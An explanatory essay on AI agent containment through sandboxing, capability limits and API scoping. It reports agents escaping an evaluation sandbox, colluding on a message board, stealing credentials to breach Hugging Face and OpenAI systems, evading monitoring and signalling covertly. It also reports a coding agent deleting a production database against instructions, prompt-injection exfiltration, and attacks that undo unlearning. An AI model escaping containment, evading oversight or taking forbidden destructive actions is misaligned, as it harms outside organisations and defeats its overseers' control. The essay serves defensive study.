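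On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents continued until their traffic brought the server down on 4 July.

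Investigators then found the administrator-level break-in. On 5 and 6 July they removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw they had identified and rebuilt the server, which kept its internet connection. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through the rebuilt server, using a different flaw. Later that day they set up a new message board, which did not require the old credential.

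The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In its *Brief independent investigation* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and found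 that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity, and by the end of that day agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that it and Hugging Face were tracing the same stolen credentials, and concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

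The alert that led to this discovery came eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face, 22 days after the alert of 27 June and 54 days after agents first got online through the package server. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This does not explain why the run continued after the June alert, even though the tool had worked and the responders had seen the message board.

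On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine beneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package server, a permitted service whose boundary failed, so the block on direct connections made little difference. OpenAI concluded that cutting direct access is not enough when shared services offer "transitive paths" out.

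On 20 July OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, cut off the sandboxes' outbound access and required every workload in that environment to run in a microVM. It later removed the package server from the environment. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists further changes, including removing other shared services that might be vulnerable.

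Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put more weight on what happened inside OpenAI. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he describes agents taking over a large part of the company's computing infrastructure. OpenAI's account supports this at least for the research cluster, which ran the virtual machines meant to contain the agents.

### Isolation that was missing from the start

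On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Configuration errors had left the connection open, so the models did not have to defeat a boundary to get out. Similar cases followed at Meta and Google.

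TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, written by a threat hunter at the security company Forescout, recounts that in some of the year's incidents the instructions also told the models they were working in a simulation. The article treats this as proof that instructions cannot make up for weak infrastructure. The false instruction probably made things worse, because a model that has been given a simulated company to attack has little reason to hold back when the company turns out to be real.

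A short script inside the sandbox can easily catch this kind of mistake. Before each run, it tries to reach a few outside addresses and cancels the run if any of them replies. The script would have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's sandboxes, though, because it tests only direct connections.

For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with internet access deliberately left on and classifiers off. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs. The other 92% of runs had none, but at the same rate, an operator with 1,000 runs a day would have about 80 with unsanctioned actions.

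### The September escape and the return to training

By September OpenAI had removed live internet access from frontier training and given its agents a saved copy of the web. On 20 September a mistake in the DNS configuration let an agent reach an outside chatbot. The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI's procedure allows about an hour between a worrying event and a pause, but the hour starts only when monitoring detects the event.

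OpenAI paused frontier training again for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents attack the training environment, and it published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that the flaws gave them limited internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) adds that they found a way to signal to each other through the timing of a shared processor, an accidental channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

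OpenAI said its agents had found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and possible to hide from its monitoring. This claim is narrow, because OpenAI acknowledged in the same statement that some agents did reach the live internet, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The claim also depends on the monitoring, which had weaknesses. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had reported a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

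OpenAI intends to keep training frontier models without live internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

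### Configuration against capability

Bad configuration contributed to these incidents, though it may not fully explain them. Anthropic's evaluations had an open connection, and the September escape began with a DNS mistake. In July, hundreds of agents shared an internet-connected server, many of them had started with the same credential, and the staff who saw the first alert let the run continue. None of these errors is specific to AI, and security engineers have warned against most of them for decades.

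However, OpenAI had tested and validated the July sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Repairing the server kept agents off the internet for only about a day after evaluations resumed. During the September pause, after OpenAI had spent two months tightening the environment, its agents still found a flaw in nearly every remaining service, which is even harder to attribute to carelessness. Sandbox escape benchmarks test the same ability under controlled conditions by placing a model in a confined environment and measuring whether it can break out.

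Suppose a sandbox can contact *n* services, and each has an independent chance *p* of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use to get out. The chance of at least one way out is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The two explanations fit together here, since good configuration lowers *n* and a more capable model raises *p*. With ten services and a 5% chance for each, the total is about 40%. Cutting the list to two services lowers it to about 10%, and so does keeping all ten and reducing the chance for each to 1%.

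Nobody knows the value of *p*, and flaws are not independent, because several services may use the same faulty component. If agents share their discoveries, only one agent needs to succeed. But if *p* is anywhere near as high as OpenAI's September tests suggest, patching services one at a time is ineffective against the strongest models, and most of the benefit comes from removing connections. OpenAI could have done this before July by filling the package server with approved software and then disconnecting it, though this would have been less convenient.

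Better configuration would probably have prevented Anthropic's breaches and the September escape, and a stricter design would have closed the route the agents took in July. But that design would not have made the sandbox reliable against every other route, and a sandbox that passes its tests now may fail against a newer model.

The July agents were also unusual. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards on tasks that were sometimes impossible, and the model behind most of the activity had been trained to be persistent. OpenAI later found in tests that its production harness and standing instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. An ordinary business agent is much less likely to look for unknown flaws in a server, and more likely to misuse a connection that is already allowed, perhaps by following instructions in an email.

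### What isolation hides from defenders

Companies usually install endpoint detection and response software on their computers to monitor programs for signs of an attack and alert the security team. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor what the agent was doing. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine isolating Claude from the host also hid its activity from the detection software, which could detect only a single process with unreadable contents.

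It is hard to isolate a process strongly and still monitor it from the host. A security tool on the host can easily inspect a process that shares the host's kernel, but a flaw in that kernel may let the process escape. A virtual machine with its own kernel protects the host better but hides more of the process's activity from the tool. Software inside the virtual machine could report that activity, but an agent that took control of the machine might be able to turn the reports off.

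So far, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity after the event, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A company can use the logs to work out what an agent did to a folder of contracts, but the damage may already be done. The network filter is better suited to real-time monitoring because traffic has to pass through it to leave the virtual machine. However, it can't be used to detect when the agent alters or deletes files in the folders it is allowed to use.

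### The refund agent's allowlist

The shop's agent is easier to confine than a coding agent because it does the same few things all day. The shop can install all its software in advance, so the sandbox needs no package server. A microVM would add about a tenth of a second to the agent's startup, which happens once a day. The filter blocks all traffic except to four destinations, and the lookup server resolves only their names.

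| Permitted destination | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|
| The developer's inference server | The developer's systems, which receive every email and order that the agent reads |
| The order database | Every customer's records, including notes that staff and other agents read |
| The payments API | Any account that the shop's credential can pay |
| The mail server | Anyone with an email address |

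If a hidden instruction in a customer's email tells the agent to upload the order records to a website, this list blocks the connection. It also blocks attempts to download malicious software and stops the agent from directly attacking other companies' servers.

The mail server leaves the largest gap because it forwards messages to people outside the shop. The agent could email the order records to a thief, and the network filter would detect only an ordinary connection to a permitted server. If the shop ran several copies of the agent and let them all write notes on orders, the copies could also pass messages to each other through the order database. A prompt injection that reached one copy could make it leave instructions in a note for the others to read. The shop can prevent this by making the notes read-only.

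The list of allowed destinations also tends to grow. If the shop hires an outside company to store the agent's logs, the sandbox gets a fifth destination, the same kind that OpenAI's agents found to be flawed in September. An employee might add a parcel-tracking site to answer a customer's question and forget to remove it. Even with only four destinations, the filter cannot determine whether a refund is deserved.

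## Capability limits: making the system less able

A network filter leaves an agent with the connections it needs for its work, and a more skilled agent can do more harm through each of them. A capability limit restricts what the AI system itself can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have had much more trouble getting past the package server if they had lacked the skill to find unknown flaws.

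Developers and operators apply these limits in the model's weights, in the harness, or at the model's boundary, where requests arrive and answers leave. A developer controls the weights and most of what happens at the boundary. The shop rents its model, so it can choose only which model to use and what its harness lets the model do.

A harness limit can resemble a restriction on permissions. Leaving out the tool for running code is a capability limit, because the agent then cannot run any. Letting the agent run code but forbidding it to delete files narrows its permissions and leaves its ability intact.

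### Absent, hidden and blocked abilities

An ability is absent when the model's weights do not contain it, so anyone who wants it has to teach it to the model. It is hidden when the weights contain it but the model does not show it in normal use. It is blocked when the model could use it but the surrounding software prevents this, for example by withholding an answer.

An ordinary user cannot easily tell these states apart, because the request fails in each case. But if someone steals the weights, blocked abilities work again at once, because the thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers and harness. The thief can also usually restore hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, so hidden abilities can return without any theft.

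| Limit | Where it acts | State of the ability | What a thief must do to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Weights | Mostly absent | Find the missing material, then train the model on it or include it in each request |
| Unlearning | Weights | Usually hidden | Fine-tune briefly |
| A smaller model | Weights | Absent or weak | Train it much further, perhaps without success |
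| Refusal training | Boundary | Hidden | Fine-tune briefly |
| Classifiers | Boundary | Blocked | Run the model without them |
| No code execution, browsing or lasting memory | Harness | Blocked | Connect the model to another harness |
| A cap on reasoning or running time | Harness | Blocked | Remove the cap |

Refusal training changes the weights, but it belongs at the boundary because it works by screening requests.

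A smaller model has usually learned less of everything, including harmless skills. A narrower model, trained on one kind of data, can still be unsafe in its own field. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on protein sequences. These models cannot write an email, but their abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The paper cites an experiment on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded certain viruses from its training data. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities.

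### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes unwanted material before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the text and some on filtered text. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents because they contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter removed every flagged document. In the last part of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless. This two-stage filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

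The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

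O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even so, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. If so, the protection depends on how hard it is to get the material that was filtered out.

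Filtering also does little if someone supplies the model with the information it lacks. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when each question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, did resist this attack. No combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. An agent with a web browser can look up much of what its training left out, so a developer who filters the data may also need to limit browsing. A person could find the same pages with a search engine, so the model adds less danger in that case.

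Filtering out whole documents also discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages, which suggests that models learn from fragments. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

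Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that this trend continues up to the size of the strongest commercial models. Developers can also train a model to be worse at a subject, as well as leaving material out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeatedly adjusted a model during pretraining so that it predicted medical text worse. At one billion parameters, bringing this model up to the level of an unfiltered one took an attacker over 20 times as many tokens of medical articles as it did after filtering alone.

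Filtering training data appears to work better for removing some abilities than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. Programming skill is probably also hard to filter out, because code and explanations of code appear throughout the data.

### Unlearning

Developers have to filter unwanted material out of the training data before pretraining, and pretraining a large model again can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Some methods fine-tune the model so that its predictions on the unwanted material get worse, while others disrupt its internal processing of that material. Most also train the model on ordinary text to preserve everything else it has learned.

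Unlearning can lower a model's score on tests of hazardous knowledge, but attacks can reverse the effect. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. The original scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. After unlearning with a method called ELM, it scored 24%, about the same as guessing. The researchers then tried 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models, and the best attack on the ELM model raised its score to 71%. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods. One method kept the score to 36% under attack, but the resulting model had trouble producing fluent text.

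Attackers can restore removed abilities without the forbidden material. In one experiment described in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most hazardous abilities. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), knowledge can also return by accident through quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A customer could quantize a model just to fit it onto a cheaper computer.

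*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only hidden it. A model that has successfully unlearned some material should behave like one trained from scratch without it. Fine-tuning the model trained from scratch on harmless text that does not contain the material should not teach it the material. Unlearned models tend to recover the material after the same fine-tuning, so they must still have retained knowledge of it.

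Unlearning could still be useful when the developer keeps the weights and users can only send prompts. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared five methods on two models. On Llama-3-8B, the methods RMU and simNPO both cut the biology score from 69% to about 25%, so a test using only direct questions would have rated them almost equal. Under the most effective attack through prompts, the score rose to only 28% with RMU but to 60% with simNPO.

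RMU succeeded, but it also lowered the model's score on safe biology close to the forbidden topics from 100% to 26%. On the other model, Zephyr-7B, RMU barely changed general knowledge but cut the score on neighbouring biology from 98% to 47%. The test had only 100 questions, which a language model wrote and no human expert checked, but a drop this large probably reflects real damage. A shop or hospital that tested only general knowledge could easily miss it.

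### Versions for different users

Developers can also leave an ability in the model and limit who can use it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that learns to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker appears at the start of its reply. The developer's server can add the marker there, but the model refuses users who paste it into a prompt. Someone who stole the model could also add the marker, because they would control the server.

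*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to give different users different weights. During training, the method directs chosen knowledge into a particular set of parameters, which the developer can later delete. One training run then yields a version with the knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. A thief who took only the second version would get much less. The tests removed Spanish or biology from Wikipedia text, so the method is unproven for weapons knowledge.

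The strongest commercial models rely largely on controls at the boundary. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's blast radius too high to ship it. It expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders harden critical systems and safeguards improve. Its later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which determine what each group of users can get from it.

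OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model with this rating can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Everyone else would get the same model with tighter restrictions. OpenAI tested Astra's exploit-writing with Daybreak Blue access rather than the default settings, so the scores reflect abilities that the default settings restrict.

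Several layers enforce the restrictions. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Classifiers check Astra's inputs and outputs, and staff look for misuse afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it flags as high risk.

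OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that do not seem related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or its coding tool, Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action, but a task sent through the API stops. If the refund agent ran on Astra and a check stopped it after it paid a refund but before it recorded the payment, an employee would have to work out what had happened.

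False alarms can outnumber real ones because attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every attack and wrongly stops one legitimate task in a thousand. If ten tasks in a million are attacks, it stops about 1,000 legitimate tasks to catch those ten. OpenAI says that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledges the limits will prevent some organisations from fixing their own weaknesses.

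### Limits in the harness

An operator who cannot change the model can still limit what it can do by leaving tools out of the harness. A model without code execution may write a program, but a person would have to run it. Without browsing, the model has only what it learned in training and what the operator supplies. These limits are easy to apply and reverse, and they hold even if someone tricks the model.

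An operator can also leave out lasting memory. Anthropic warns that a prompt injection saved in an agent's memory or files returns each time the agent starts. An agent that starts fresh with every task loses the injection along with everything else from earlier tasks. Anthropic says that claude.ai's temporary containers, which cannot reach the user's own files, minimize the potential damage but also limit what Claude can do for the user.

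The operator can also cap how long a model works. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting often called reasoning effort controls how many tokens they spend on it. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more likely to join the message board and the attacks when they used more reasoning tokens and when the task was harder. Some of the agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow.

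Having more steps in which to go out of bounds would explain part of this. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of going out of bounds at each step, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps and a 63% chance in 1,000. OpenAI also reports that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working, so the chance per step may have risen as they ran out of legitimate ideas.

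The effect of reasoning effort is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because hard tasks take more reasoning. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that held the task fixed. It had also turned off its production safeguards, so the size of the effect might be very different in an ordinary product.

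A cap would still probably reduce this behaviour, because an agent that stops early has fewer chances to misbehave. But it would also prevent honest work on hard problems, and it would do little about agents that leave notes for each other, since a new agent could continue where a stopped one left off. Giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible might help more. On 8 May, weeks before the attack, an agent with a spreadsheet task needed files it could not reach. It reasoned at length, then tried and failed to get online through the package server.

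More capable models do not necessarily show more of this behaviour. OpenAI later gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measured the models' tendencies, which can change in a new situation.

### The usefulness dilemma

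Bostrom's worry about stunting is that an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful. If the abilities that make a system dangerous are the same ones that make it useful, weakening it until it is safe would remove most of its usefulness. People would also have little reason to choose a weak system when they could have a strong one.

In cybersecurity, someone who wants to repair a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. The defender then needs a fix and the attacker needs a working attack, but defenders also write attacks to show that a flaw is real and urgent. A limit that allowed a system to find flaws but not exploit them would prevent it from doing part of a defender's job, and it would still help attackers find flaws.

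The cybersecurity half of Diamant and colleagues' experiment shows how imprecise current tools are. The original Llama-3-8B scored 44% on hazardous security questions and 97% on safe ones from the same field. RMU cut the hazardous score to 27% and resisted attacks, but the safe score fell to 25% and general knowledge collapsed as well. Another method, NPO, kept the safe score at 77%, but prompt-based attacks brought the hazardous score back to 42%. The models were small and the methods imperfect, so the experiment does not prove that hazardous and safe knowledge are inseparable.

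The next step of the argument is weaker, because safety also depends on who uses an ability and what they can use it against. Skill at finding software flaws is less dangerous when a vetted defender uses it, and less dangerous still once widely used software has fewer flaws. Access tiers and Anthropic's plan to wait for defenders both rely on this. They reduce the danger without making the model worse at its work, but someone who stole the weights would bypass both the vetting and the classifiers.

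People sometimes want a weaker system, because smaller models are usually cheaper and faster. Defenders are less likely to accept one, because an attacker may have an unrestricted model, perhaps an open-weight one, which would put a company with a restricted model at a disadvantage.

In narrower work the dilemma often disappears. Rathi and Radford removed most of a model's medical knowledge without noticeable harm to its knowledge of biology, even though the subjects are close. Handling refunds has much less in common with hacking. An agent that answers refund requests has to read carefully, compare dates and write politely, and it would do this just as well if it had never learned how to find a flaw in a server. But an agent that can pay deserved refunds can also pay undeserved ones, so part of the dilemma remains.

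### A weaker refund agent

The shop can't filter a rented model's training data, so its main decision is which model to rent. It could collect 1,000 old emails for which it knows the right decision, add some prompt injections, and test several models on them. The smallest model that passes is a sensible choice if the standard is high enough. If a small model gets 4% of refunds wrong and a large one gets 1% wrong, the small model will make about six mistakes in 150 daily refunds, compared with one or two for the large one. A weaker model may also be easier to fool with a hidden instruction. By choosing it, the shop would accept more mistakes every day to reduce a hacking risk that its sandbox already covers fairly well.

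Limits in the harness interfere less with the shop's work. The agent doesn't need a web browser or a tool for running code. It can start fresh with each email, so an injection that succeeds once does not affect the next customer. It would then have no memory that a customer had claimed three broken kettles in a month, but the harness can supply the refund history from the order database each time.

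Most emails take about four steps: looking up the order, checking the refund history, issuing the refund and sending a reply. A cap of ten steps leaves room for awkward cases. If a customer gives an order number that does not exist, an agent without a cap might keep searching other people's orders for a match. With the cap and an instruction to pass unclear cases to staff, it stops after a few lookups and leaves the email for an employee.

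## API scoping: limiting which actions are permitted

API scoping restricts which functions, data and parameters an agent's credential lets it use, without changing the agent's abilities. The server refuses any request outside those limits, even if the agent is capable of making it. These restrictions matter even for a small model with few tools, which can still refund the wrong person if its job includes issuing refunds.

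### How a scoped call works

Suppose a customer's kettle arrives broken and the refund agent tries to pay back €35 on order 1182.

1. Before the agent runs, the shop asks the payments company for a credential and names the permissions it should carry, such as reading payments and creating refunds.
2. The payments company issues the credential, a string too long to guess, and records the permissions that go with it.
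3. When the model requests the refund, the harness sends the request to the payments API with the credential attached.
4. The API's server checks that the credential is genuine and still valid.
5. The server checks the function (may this credential create refunds?), the resource (does order 1182 belong to this shop?) and the parameters (is €35 more than the customer paid?).
6. If every check succeeds, the server issues the refund. Otherwise it returns an error, which the harness passes to the model.

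If the payments company's permissions are too coarse, the shop can run some of these checks itself, in a proxy between the harness and the API.

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, lets one company's software get limited access to an account at another. The software asks for scopes, which are short names for permissions, and the account's owner approves them. An authorization server then issues an access token that carries those scopes. The owner doesn't give the software a password and can withdraw the token at any time. OAuth lets each service decide what its scopes mean, so a scope called "refunds" might allow refunds of any size at one company and only small ones at another.

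Access tokens often expire within minutes or hours, which limits how long a stolen one is useful. Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the host computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token that has fewer permissions and lasts for one session. Anyone who needs to stop the agent can revoke that token without logging the user out.

An operator can also keep the credential away from the agent by having a proxy outside the sandbox attach it to each outgoing request. The agent then cannot leak the credential but can still use it, so the proxy has to check each request before attaching the credential.

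### Coarse and fine scopes

| What the scope restricts | Example for the refund agent | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The service | Anything the shop's payments account can do | Payments to strangers, changed bank details |
| Reading or writing | Read payments and create refunds | A refund on any order |
| Particular records | Only orders placed by the customer who wrote | Too large a refund on one of those orders |
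| Parameter values | No more than the customer paid | A full refund for a false claim |
| Where the data came from | The amount has to come from the order database, not the email | The correct amount for a false claim |

Each row adds a restriction to the ones above it. Coarse scopes are easy for an API company to offer because they suit every customer. Fine scopes depend on facts about a particular business, so the business usually has to write them. A rule that is too strict will block legitimate work.

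*aiAuthZ* (2026) measured how much legitimate work such limits block, using a system that checks an agent's requests on a separate machine. In simulated banking tasks, the system allowed payments only to known payees. No attack succeeded, but the two models tested also resisted every attack without the system. The share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 100% to 80%, because the rule blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. These figures are rough, since there were only 20 test pairs per condition. A similar rule would block much less of the refund agent's legitimate work, since a refund nearly always goes to someone who has already paid the shop.

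### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool's provider runs an MCP server that lists the tool's functions, and any compatible harness can call them. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, explains that MCP uses OAuth's roles. An authorization server deals with the user and issues a short-lived token, and the client in the harness sends it to the MCP server, which accepts or rejects it.

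Under Model Context Protocol (2025), each token is meant for one MCP server, which the client must name when requesting the token. If each server also checks that the tokens it receives were meant for it, a dishonest tool provider cannot reuse a token it received on another server. WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both steps.

Authorization in MCP is also optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). Servers that run on the user's machine take credentials from their environment, such as the machine's settings, instead of following the scheme. Any other program that can read those settings, including an agent, may be able to use the credentials.

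A long task may need permissions that nobody expected at the start. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists a new way for servers to request further scopes as they become necessary, so a user need not grant everything in advance. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says the July 2026 revision clarifies that clients should keep the scopes they requested earlier when they ask for more. This avoids repeated requests, but an agent's permissions tend to grow during a task as a result.

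The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) rules mostly determine which client may call which server, so a shop that wants to cap refunds at €100 has to enforce the cap in the server's own code or in a proxy.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry records that the agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 and was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and that it had been told in writing not to run destructive commands unless asked. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

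The agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the company had no idea the token also allowed every other action in Railway's API, including deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

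In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest scope available. Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, as well as OAuth access with more detailed permissions. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

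The first three kinds of token differ in where they work, but as Abdelwahab describes them, none is limited to a function such as managing domain names. A token limited to the staging environment would have kept the agent out of production. But a company usually attaches its domain names to production, so even a token for one project might have allowed the deletion. PocketOS needed a token that restricted both what the agent could do and where it could do it. The deletion took nine seconds, so a short lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it.

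Railway's other weakness was that its API deleted volumes immediately, while its website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and delays the deletion of backups. It recovered all of the customer's data. The backups had only appeared to be missing, although the OECD's entry lists them as deleted.

Railway also recommends that agents use its MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. The server would have greatly limited what this agent could do. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, however, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

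RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* advises giving each application its own token with the fewest permissions it needs. PocketOS had a token for one purpose, as this advice recommends, but Railway gave that token full permissions.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a folder holding both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users had no permission to change the billing records, but they could tell the compiler where to save its output. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate permission on behalf of someone who lacks it.

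Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe an agent under prompt injection in the same terms. A customer cannot issue refunds, but the refund agent can, and a hidden instruction in the customer's email may get the agent to issue one. The payments company receives a valid credential and a properly formed request, so it cannot tell that anything is wrong.

Scoping limits the damage from an attack even if nobody recognises the attack. Someone who has complete control of the model can cause only the harm that the credential's permitted actions can cause. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) makes this argument for a policy (rules about which actions are allowed) that the operator sets before the attack. Even an attacker who knows the policy can only steer the agent among permitted actions.

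The argument depends on *A* being as small as the operator believes, and in Claude Cowork it was larger. Cowork's network filter permitted traffic to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a file with hidden instructions could make the agent upload other files from the user's folder to someone else's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist entry as permission to contact a server, but the entry also permitted every function the server offered, for any account.

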